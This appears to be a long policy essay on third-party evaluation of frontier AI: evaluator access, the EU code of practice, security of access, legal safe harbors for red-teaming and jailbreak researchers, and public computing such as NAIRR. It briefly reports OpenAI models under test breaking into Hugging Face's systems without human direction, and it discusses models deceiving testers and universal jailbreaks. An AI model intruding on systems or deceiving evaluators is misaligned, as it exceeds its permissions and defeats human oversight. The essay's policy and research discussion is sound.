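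At least one difficulty on Axios' list is a lack of money, which better access to models wouldn't fix. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder cybersecurity test that used serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

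Academics mostly get help paying to use models. Anthropic gives researchers free credits for work on AI safety and alignment, but not for non-public or experimental models. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* subsidises research on risks, responsible deployment and effects on society, and especially encourages people with few financial or institutional resources to apply. These programmes let more people run the tests that any customer could run. This is useful for studying released models, but on the access view, it addresses a shortage of money when the main shortage is access. Researchers who fear an account ban for probing safeguards also have a legal problem.

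Access also tends to come late. Companies often use a model internally before they sell it, and the outside safety tests of GPT-5 ended only after OpenAI had deployed the model broadly among its own staff. xAI and Z.ai said their outside tests finished before broad internal deployment.

The gap became harder to dismiss in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing safety tests acted without human direction to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hobbhahn argued that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, so public release is no longer the important threshold. Some evaluators therefore want to start evaluating models while they are still in training. Most access proposals would give evaluators more time just before release, which wouldn't allow this.

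### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the code, contains the most detailed official rules on access for outside evaluators. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must complete a full assessment in which qualified independent evaluators test it for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. During development, signatories can rely on lighter tests of their own, so the requirement has little effect on models that companies so far use only internally.

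The code requires companies to give external evaluators "adequate" access, information, time and other resources, including computing power. Where appropriate, this can include access to activations, gradients, written reasoning and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code applies the same list to a company's internal evaluation teams, which gives some support to Apollo's demand for equal treatment.

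How much access the code requires depends largely on the word "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these three standards as corresponding to AL1, AL2 and AL3, though the code contains no such levels. Best practice means the methods that developers accept as best at the time, so a company could try to justify limited access by pointing out that its competitors offer no more. But the code also requires evaluations to use state-of-the-art techniques and to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers. Apollo wants the EU to issue guidelines on what state-of-the-art access means.

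Under one of the two exceptions to the requirement for outside evaluation, a company can skip it for a model that is at least as safe as an accepted reference model with respect to the risk in question. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests (apart from small gains that don't matter for the risk), and have no known differences that would make it materially more dangerous. A model that clearly advances the frontier in a dangerous field shouldn't qualify. However, the reference model can be one released before the code was published in July 2025, and the code doesn't require outsiders to have tested the reference model.

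The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. It must search early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it can still release the model. This complicates the view that access matters more than talent, because under the code a shortage of qualified people can remove the company's duty to provide access.

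After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the exception for safer models applies. This is far more access than the companies' programmes for academics offer. The Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act, including the power to demand access to models, were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

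### The security objection

Companies have a serious reason to keep outsiders away from a model's internals. A stolen frontier model would be valuable to a competitor or a hostile state, and a thief could strip out its safeguards. Even limited access can reveal secrets, since researchers have worked out details of a closed model's architecture from its output probabilities alone.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) includes a matrix that rates each type of access as a low, medium or high contributor to risks such as theft, tampering and accidental leaks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and cybersecurity.

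Write access, the power to change a model's internals, was rated the most dangerous. It rated high for tampering, bypassing safeguards, harmful use of the model and intruders keeping a way in. Read access to the internals rated high for theft and accidental exposure. Ordinary queries were rated among the least risky overall. They still rated high for bypassing safeguards, and medium for theft because someone can train a copycat model on another model's answers.

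These ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues describe some of the threats as hypothetical. Their real example closest to an evaluator leak is Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. Meta distributed it to approved outside researchers without adequate restrictions, and the full model ended up on a file-sharing network. The leak is a good argument against handing over copies of a model, but weaker evidence against letting evaluators work on one that stays on the company's servers.

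The matrix conflicts with one part of the case for access. Charnock and colleagues include retraining in AL2, which they think is unlikely to pose significant security risks, while Hurel and colleagues put it under write access, their riskiest type. Controls narrow this disagreement, because the matrix describes dangers that they are meant to reduce. If evaluators retrain a separate copy inside a sealed environment and the company deletes it afterwards, they can't tamper with the version that customers use. They could still produce a dangerous model or learn how to defeat the safeguards, so the company has to vet them and control what they take away. The matrix's broad "read access" category also groups activations with weights, although an evaluator looking for test awareness needs only the activations.

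Several tools are meant to give auditors deep access without releasing the model. Casper and colleagues describe an interface that would let auditors run white-box methods on the company's servers without being able to copy the parameters. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. Secure enclaves use protected hardware to hide the model's parameters from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the company. Zero-knowledge proofs could let a company prove a statement about its training data without revealing the data.

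None of these is a complete answer yet. Casper and colleagues considered designing a flexible and secure interface an open research problem, partly because an auditor could reconstruct the model's parameters from some combinations of internal signals. Charnock and colleagues say that enclaves still need all parties to be online at once, and that privacy-preserving tools probably have to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large models. Company staff must also set up and supervise the access, and those with the right experience may be busy with the release. Apollo suggests isolated testing environments but leaves the technical details to future research.

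The most practical option for white-box work may be the least technical one, which is for evaluators to work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Companies already trust their own employees with these models under confidentiality agreements and access controls, which is one reason some people now want evaluators to have nearly the same access as staff.

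## The case for legal protection of researchers

Outsiders need a company's cooperation to study the internals of a closed model, but once the model is released, anyone with an account can do useful research on it. People who prioritize legal protection for researchers argue that thousands of them could be looking for flaws in released models now, and that companies discourage this work by treating it as misuse.

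Later proposals build on the argument in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The paper lists many weaknesses that outsiders had found in released models, including some that involved languages with little training data and one that let customers remove a model's safeguards by retraining it through the company's own service.

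Outsiders are still finding ways around frontier models' safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets around a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that one of them tested four frontier models by combining simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the models.

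### How companies' terms deter research

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. A company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, such as asking for hate speech or trying to defeat its filters. Anyone who breaks the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, so the company can close their account or sue. At least six of the seven companies had terms that prohibited much of the research that had uncovered flaws.

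OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and offered some legal protection. The protection mostly covered work on traditional problems, such as breaking into another user's account, and usually did not cover a researcher who got a chatbot to produce weapons instructions. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to some academic safety research after reading an early draft of the paper.

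Researchers who lost an account often had little recourse. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies, and only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement. A ban can also end a researcher's unrelated projects that use the same account. Partly for this reason, many researchers preferred to study Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own computers without an account, although ease of access is a poor guide to which models most need testing.

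### How much research is lost

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge whether the companies had good reasons. The one case they describe is that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of their paper, who helped show that Midjourney's image generator could closely imitate copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Suspensions without refunds can cost users hundreds of dollars, and the company's bans on their credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

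*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* also cites colleagues who said they chose milder topics or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. In a talk of the same title, Longpre said that less prominent researchers fear losing their accounts and perhaps their chances of a job at the companies. A safe harbor could help researchers keep their accounts, but it could not protect their job prospects.

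This evidence doesn't show how common the problem is. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their informal sample leaves out people who gave up or never started, which would understate the problem. The sample could also overstate it, because researchers who had lost an account may have been more willing than others to talk about their experience. Longpre and colleagues also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly, and their list of published jailbreaks shows that the terms haven't stopped this kind of work. The terms more likely affect who does the research and which risks they study.

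A survey that included people who had abandoned projects would help show how much research is lost. Companies could also publish how many suspended users said they were doing research, and how many of those users the companies reinstated.

### Two promises

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue or threaten good-faith researchers, and would waive any terms of service that forbid their work. If someone else sued, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

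A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers, offer a transparent appeals process, and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. It would also agree not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt the company.

In return, researchers would test only the systems that the policy covers and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, to give the company time to fix the problem. They would also have to avoid disrupting the service, harming users or deliberately looking at other people's data. Anyone who came across such data by accident would have to stop, report it and delete all copies.

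The paper came out alongside the open letter of March 2024, whose more than 350 signatories asked for both protections. The idea came partly from an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute proposal to protect people who study social media platforms.

Suppose a researcher suspects that a popular chatbot will give dangerous chemical instructions when asked in a rarely used language, and plans to test this with 300 forbidden requests. Without either promise, the company's automated system closes the account after 40. If 12 of those 40 requests worked, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. The same proportion over 300 requests would narrow the range to about 25–35%.

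A researcher who breaks a company's terms to find a flaw takes a legal risk by disclosing it. Reporting the flaw gives the company a written record of the violation, and publishing it could bring a lawsuit. The researcher might therefore say nothing, tell only a few colleagues, or post the method anonymously online, where criminals could use it before the company fixes the flaw.

With only the legal promise, the researcher can report the flaw and later publish it without fear that the company will sue. But the account still closes after 40 requests, so the evidence is weak and the researcher can't check whether the fix works. With only the technical promise, the researcher can finish the experiment, but a cautious university lawyer might object to publication. With both, the researcher can send all 300 requests, report the flaw, wait the 90 days, test the fix and publish.

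Even then, the company might not respond. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, attaching redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may be one reason companies don't respond, because a record that a company knew about a danger could help someone sue it for negligence.

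### What US law adds

Besides the contract between a company and its customer, two American laws could apply to this work. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break this law merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain, but it left open whether a restriction written only into a contract or policy can make access unauthorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to someone who uses prompts to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

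Longpre and colleagues say the legal risk is real because companies have used the computer-access law against security researchers. They also point to a copyright case in which OpenAI alleged that *The New York Times* had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence. However, OpenAI was defending itself against the newspaper's lawsuit, and Longpre and colleagues cite no case of an AI developer suing a safety researcher. On this evidence, an account ban is a more immediate danger to researchers than a lawsuit.

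A company can't promise immunity from criminal prosecution, and generating certain images is illegal in some places, even as a test. In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the computer-access law. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, told CyberScoop in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

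Researchers also sought an exemption from section 1201 so that they could study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The US Copyright Office considers such requests every three years, and in October 2024 the Librarian of Congress followed its advice and refused this one. The Office accepted that the research mattered, but concluded that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, so an exemption wouldn't remove them. This reasoning supports the view that researchers need companies to protect their accounts.

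### Could criminals claim protection?

Companies prohibit jailbreaking because criminals do it as well as researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so they can design explosives and plan attacks. If companies protected researchers, a criminal might claim to be one.

This is a weak objection to the legal safe harbor. Protection would depend on what a person did, which a court could examine afterwards, and it would not cover illegal conduct. Someone who used a jailbreak to plan an attack, or sold it instead of reporting it, would not be protected. Fear of a lawsuit for breaking the terms of service is also unlikely to stop a terrorist.

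The objection is stronger against the technical safe harbor, because a company suspends an account to stop harm before it happens. A researcher and an attacker may send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues recognise this problem and offer two solutions. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance and give them access that the company can trace. The institution would then be responsible for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could suspend suspicious accounts as usual and restore those of real researchers on appeal.

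Vetting lets an approved experiment run without interruption, but it favours people with an institution behind them, and a company could approve only a few friendly partners. Appeals are open to anyone, but the researcher in the example would still have to stop after 40 requests and wait. Vetting seems better for weapons research, since nobody can take back a dangerous answer once a user has it. For tests of bias or privacy, where a single answer is much less dangerous, appeals should usually be enough.

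### Where to report a flaw

Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* adds a system for reporting flaws to the safe harbor proposal. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) explain that the same flaw often affects several companies' models, but researchers may tell only one company or nobody.

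The paper proposes a standard report that describes the flaw, the system and how to reproduce the problem. For bad outputs, the report should also state how often they occur, which is hard to measure if the company closes the researcher's account early. Companies would give researchers legal protection and pay bounties for safety flaws as well as security flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to every affected company and publish it after a delay. Cybersecurity has had a similar body, CERT/CC, since 1988.

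Part of this system now exists. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* (2026) and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The team built a free tool that produces one report for several recipients. It was still a demonstration when they released it in July 2026, and Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre acknowledged in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports.

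### Who has adopted these protections

HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research. They also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if third parties sue them. HackerOne says that companies shouldn't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and that they can't withdraw protection retroactively.

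This is close to the legal safe harbor of 2024. It protects researchers' accounts less, since the commitments announced at launch included no appeals process or duty to restore access. Adoption is voluntary and doesn't change which systems a company's programme covers.

CyberScoop and SiliconANGLE named no AI developer that had adopted the framework at launch. Anthropic's main bug-bounty policy on HackerOne, dated May 2026, has a blank AI safe harbor field, which suggests that the company hadn't adopted it. The policy still leaves good faith to Anthropic's "sole determination", contrary to HackerOne's standard. It also excludes jailbreaks, although it gives an email address for reporting them.

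Terms vary among the other companies. The table combines Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 account with the companies' own policies. For Cohere and OpenAI's safe harbor, it also uses the position that *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) described in February 2025.

| Developer | Terms for people who find jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weapons-related bounty requires acceptance and a non-disclosure agreement; a separate unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is open to anyone without one |
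| OpenAI | Weapons-related bounty requires acceptance and a non-disclosure agreement; legal safe harbor covers some research on model flaws and, in limited cases, academic safety research |
| Google DeepMind | Excluded from its vulnerability programme; users can flag a bad answer inside the product |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Excluded from its bug bounty; an email address accepts reports |
| Meta | Excluded from its vulnerability programme |
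| Cohere | Permits stress testing if researchers disclose flaws responsibly, but makes no explicit legal promise |

The non-disclosure agreements are a particular problem for policymakers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the agreements can indefinitely prevent a researcher from telling a government or another affected developer about a flaw. Participants in Anthropic's weapons-related programme need the company's consent to discuss even flaws it has fixed. A company may have good reason to keep a dangerous prompt secret, but this is a weak reason to conceal that its safeguards failed.

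Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks shows that better terms are possible. Researchers can publish after coordinating the timing with the company and can report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic introduced the programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic is open about cyber jailbreaks and secretive about weapons jailbreaks.

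Legislators could supply that pressure more consistently. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) proposed that Congress create a safe harbor, and the 2025 brief by Klyman and colleagues said that policymakers should mandate one if companies didn't act voluntarily. In California, Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbors for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 protected whistleblowers but included no safe harbor for outside researchers.

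The EU has gone further through its voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it agree not to retaliate legally or technically, such as through lawsuits or account bans, against independent evaluators to whom they give access after a model's release, provided the evaluators meet conditions much like the duties in the 2024 proposal. This protection does not necessarily extend to researchers with ordinary accounts.

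### The limits of a safe harbor

A safe harbor would give policymakers more evidence about released models from researchers who don't need a company's approval to start work. It wouldn't let those researchers test a model before release, examine its activations, or see the company's records. A protected researcher could prove that a chatbot gives out weapons instructions, but couldn't establish whether the company's own testers had found the flaw before release or how many customers had already exploited it.

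## The case for public computing power for academic research

A safe harbor protects people who already have the means to do research. Many academics say they lack them, because checking a company's work can take far more computing power than a university owns. They want governments to provide the computing power. The shortage is mainly of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models.

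Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues connect this shortage to oversight in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), arguing that academics are well placed to criticise powerful models because they don't sell them and, if tenured, are hard to fire. One co-author of a well-known paper on the dangers of language models reportedly lost a job at Google over it. Academics also share more of their work. In a sample of 94 papers presenting new models at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, purely academic teams released their code 81% of the time, about 32 percentage points more than the estimated rate for purely corporate teams.

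Researchers can check some claims about a model only by retraining it with one thing changed. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, give the example of CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that links images to text. Researchers at first credited much of its success to its training objective. Controlled experiments published in 2023 by Google, rather than by a university, showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought.

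### What the surveys found

The term "compute divide" goes back to *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), a study of 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. After 2012, large technology firms and elite universities both increased their presence at the main AI conferences. Ahmed and Wahed therefore described a divide between large firms and non-elite universities, rather than between companies and academics in general.

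Besiroglu and colleagues identified which of 650 notable models ranked in the top quarter for computing power among models of their time. Universities built about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

Over three weeks in April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers from 35 institutions about the computing power available to them. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The sample is small, and because respondents came through social media and word of mouth, it may overrepresent researchers who are dissatisfied with their resources.

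A larger study reached a similar figure. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs. Only about 13% of the papers dealt with pre-training, and researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models most.

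That median probably understates the computing power the research took. Only about one in six papers gave the number of GPUs used, and where the researchers could compare a paper with its author's account, 46% of authors had used more than they reported. A study of published papers also can't count the experiments that people ruled out because they had too few GPUs, since people with four GPUs design projects that four can run.

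It is less clear that more computing power leads to better research. Hao and colleagues found that papers from institutions with more computing power tended to receive more citations, but richer institutions also have better-known researchers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases its conclusion on papers from leading language-processing conferences. Citations are also a poor test of the argument for public computing power, because a careful replication of a company's safety claim could matter a great deal to a regulator but attract few citations.

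### The National AI Research Resource

The main American program providing public computing power for academic research is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). It started as a two-year pilot in January 2024, and NSF expected to support 25 to 50 projects at first, according to Axios (2024). By September 2026, it had supported over 800 projects according to NSF, or about 900 research teams and educators according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

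NAIRR mostly connects researchers with machines that other programmes or companies own. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. A researcher at an eligible American organisation submits a proposal of up to three pages, which must show in detail how much computing the project needs. At least two reviewers assess it. A committee that includes every resource provider then matches successful projects to machines, sometimes granting less computing than the researcher requested. The decision can take three months, and setting up the account can take another three weeks. Researchers have a year to use their allocation and must make their results public.

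A wait of nearly four months between application and start is fine for a doctoral thesis, but slow for testing a new frontier model. The programme also offers small start-up allocations within two weeks, for projects of up to three months on a single machine. The rule about open results would need some flexibility for research on weapons risks, where a responsible researcher may have to withhold details.

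Free computing time doesn't automatically reach the researchers who lack it. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that from 2014 to 2023, America's most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71% of the users of national computing resources and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Those figures predate NAIRR, but NAIRR draws on many of the same machines and also requires a technical proposal. Researchers at smaller institutions often have less help writing one and more teaching to do.

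### What the $35 million pays for

In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to set up a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), offers a single award of up to $35 million in total for up to five years, and Bruch's announcement of the award gives the same terms. The average over five years is therefore $7 million a year, not the $35 million a year ($175 million in total) that Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* had reported earlier.

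None of this money buys computing power for researchers. Under the call, the centre may not acquire or operate the hardware that researchers use. It will run a single website for applications, train and support users, and coordinate the organisations that supply the machines. This should make the existing machines easier to use, which matters for universities without specialist engineers.

An NSF spokesperson told FedScoop that the award for the centre comes from the agency's normal appropriations. NSF's funding fell by $310 million, or 3%, in fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. NSF has announced larger sums for AI, but for other programmes. Skinner, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, describes a $400 million award for 20 laboratories that AI can program remotely. A $100 million programme for regional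 AI infrastructure hubs, which ExecutiveGov reported in August 2026, is closer to what academics want because it is meant to widen access to advanced computing.

NAIRR also has no permanent basis in law, so a future NSF director could let it lapse, and researchers can't plan long projects around it. Two House members, one from each party, reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in March 2025 to establish the programme formally. OpenMined's *Two Years In* notes that the bill would allow NAIRR to accept donations from companies. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced legislation in 2026, but MeriTalk reported that the programme still lacked permanent status as of September that year.

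### The price of a frontier training run

Supporters sometimes speak as if public machines could let universities compete with the leading companies. A rough calculation shows how far off that is.

Take a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. An H100, a widely used data-centre GPU made by NVIDIA, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second. Large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. The run therefore takes

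10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this run would cost about $139 million, and at $3 it would cost $208 million. NSF's entire Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which funds most of the agency's research computing, spent $249 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to NSF (2026). Even at the lower price, one run would take more than half of that. These estimates leave out staff, data, failed attempts and the many smaller experiments that come before a final run.

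A NAIRR allocation is much smaller. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a guide for applicants, presents a request for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus time on another type of chip, as an excellent example. This is a model application rather than an average one. The training run would need almost 1,400 times as many GPU-hours, and a run at the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations would need about 140 times as many.

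Other governments have built larger machines. The UK's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in July 2025, and the government plans to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. The EU's supercomputing partnership opened JUPITER in Germany in September 2025 and runs a network of "AI factories" that serve start-ups and small businesses as well as scientists. Khandelwal and colleagues mention a Swiss initiative with 10,000 GPUs for the country's universities. The table shows how long each would take to perform 10^26 operations at the speed assumed above, if it did nothing else.

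| Public machines | H100-class chips | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Five NSF-funded systems in the NAIRR pilot, combined | 1,360 | 5.8 years |
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,448 | 17 months |
| Swiss AI initiative | 10,000 | 9.5 months |
| JUPITER (EU) | about 24,000 | 4 months |

The American total leaves out the larger NSF facility in Texas and the Department of Energy's supercomputers. Even so, the table suggests that Europe could train a model above California's threshold on a public machine, but only if hundreds of other research groups gave up their time on it for months.

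California has no comparable machine. SB 53 created a consortium to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute and required a report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

### Open-weight models and company models

Most academic safety research doesn't require training a frontier model. Public computing power can let researchers run experiments on open-weight models that they otherwise couldn't.

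Some open-weight models have a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the parameters fill 1,000 gigabytes of memory, and the GPUs that better-equipped academics use hold 80 gigabytes each. Loading the model therefore takes at least 13 GPUs, and retraining it takes many more. The typical respondent in the 2024 survey had four GPUs, and 41% said their institution's cluster couldn't spread one job across several machines. With 50,000 GPU-hours, a team could run 16 GPUs continuously for about four months, which is enough for a serious study of the model's activations.

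NAIRR already supports work of this kind. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University, uses NAIRR resources to let researchers across the country examine the internal workings of large language models. A shared service like this may be a better use of public money than many separate allocations, because teams don't each have to set up the same enormous model.

Policymakers can also learn something about closed models from such research, since some attacks developed on open-weight models also work on closed ones. But a method that works on an open-weight model may fail on a closed one with different training and safeguards, and the best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier.

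Public GPUs don't help researchers test a closed model, which runs only on machines that its developer controls or approves. Researchers need money for queries instead. If a team tries each of 500 tasks 20 times, and the model writes 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) per attempt, the total is a billion tokens. At $15 per million, the price in one of Michael and Middelkoop's examples, the test costs $15,000. A university department could pay that for a single study, but probably not for every new model from every major developer. Paying for queries also doesn't give the team a helpful-only version, a higher rate limit or permission to probe the safeguards.

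The strongest case for public computing power is that it would help independent researchers develop and check methods on open models, including methods that government institutes or embedded evaluators could later use on closed ones. This is a narrower goal than enabling universities to rival companies.

### How much goes to safety research

NAIRR began with a focus on safety, though it defined the subject loosely. MeriTalk reported that the first call invited projects on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". The 35 projects that won access ranged from the safety of language models to identifying agricultural pests, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects*. By May 2024, a call that the University of Rhode Island circulated listed AI methods for scientific discovery first among its themes. The current focus areas still include interpretability, security and trust, but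 group them with scientific discovery in a single item. The other five cover subjects such as automation, simulation and training students.

NSF's announcement of the operations centre gives no breakdown of projects by subject. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes five projects, two of which concern the security or inner workings of AI models: the Deep Inference Fabric and a study of how attackers could make coding assistants insert malicious code. A third tests whether AI models can untie knots in a simulation, and the others concern crop pests and cancer treatment. NSF chose these examples for publicity, so they are weak evidence of the share of all projects that study the security or inner workings of AI models.

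The nearest available estimate is for grants, not computing time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* reviewed a random sample of NSF awards from 2018 to 2022 and estimated that 10–15% of the agency's AI funding went to trustworthy AI, including only about 2% to interpretability. "Trustworthy AI" includes privacy and fairness, so the share for questions about frontier models was probably smaller. The title, abstract and resources of every NAIRR award are public, so someone could calculate NAIRR's own share directly.

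Most of NAIRR's 900 teams and educators appear to be using AI to study subjects other than AI, so it would be wrong to count all 900 as added capacity for checking AI companies. Their work is a legitimate purpose for a science agency, and the government is expanding it. Bruch reports that the operations centre is aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

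The government can award computing time on a much larger scale. INCITE (2026), which allocates time on the Department of Energy's largest supercomputers, gave one drug-discovery project 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora. Each node has six GPUs, so this is 7.8 million GPU-hours, or 156 times the model NAIRR request. Existing public machines could support an AI safety project of that size if the agencies made it a priority.

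Besiroglu and colleagues recommended prioritizing research that companies are likely to neglect, including the safety, security and interpretability of large models. A simple way to do this would be to reserve a share of public computing power for it. A tenth of the 1,360 chips in the table, running all year, would supply about 1.2 million chip-hours, enough for 24 projects of 50,000 hours each. At $2 an hour, those chip-hours are worth about $2.4 million. The scientists who now use them would lose them, but policymakers would get a lot of independent research in return.

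### Donated credits and public money

Part of NAIRR's capacity comes from the companies that independent researchers might want to investigate. NSF lists $30 million from NVIDIA and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. Another partner promised a million GPU-hours. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in model access for research on safety, evaluation and effects on society. Anthropic offered Claude to ten researchers working on climate change.

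Donors often choose what research they support. Microsoft later offered up to $3.5 million in credits for drug discovery, new materials and chip design, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships*. These projects may be excellent, but they are unlikely to produce findings that reflect badly on Microsoft. OpenAI's offer is the better model for policy research because it supports work that could reveal problems with OpenAI's own products.

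Donors can also stop providing computing power. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the NVIDIA, Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause". The companies may have delivered what they promised, but researchers who relied on them would have to find other machines at short notice.

The matching committee is also a concern because it includes representatives of the companies that provide resources. Researchers who request only government-funded machines can keep their proposals hidden from these companies, which helps protect anyone studying an open-weight model. But a company has to know about any request for donated access to its own model. A public fund that paid ordinary commercial prices for this access would make researchers less dependent on the developer's goodwill.

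Public funding has its own risks. Brandi Geurkink, who runs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that researchers need independence from governments as well as from companies. NSF began cancelling grants in April 2025 after the Department of Government Efficiency judged them too focused on diversity. The cancelled work included research on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. A state cluster such as CalCompute would give researchers an alternative to federal machines, but Geurkink wants safeguards for state programmes too.

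## The case that governments should test the models themselves

Public computing power and legal protection help researchers outside government, but neither gives them access to a closed model before its release. Some people therefore want governments to employ the evaluators and run the tests. They argue that only a state can force a company to hand over a model, handle secrets about weapons, and answer to voters for the result.

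The simplest argument for government testing is that governments can require it. Universities and nonprofits need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, but a legislature can make testing a condition of selling the model.

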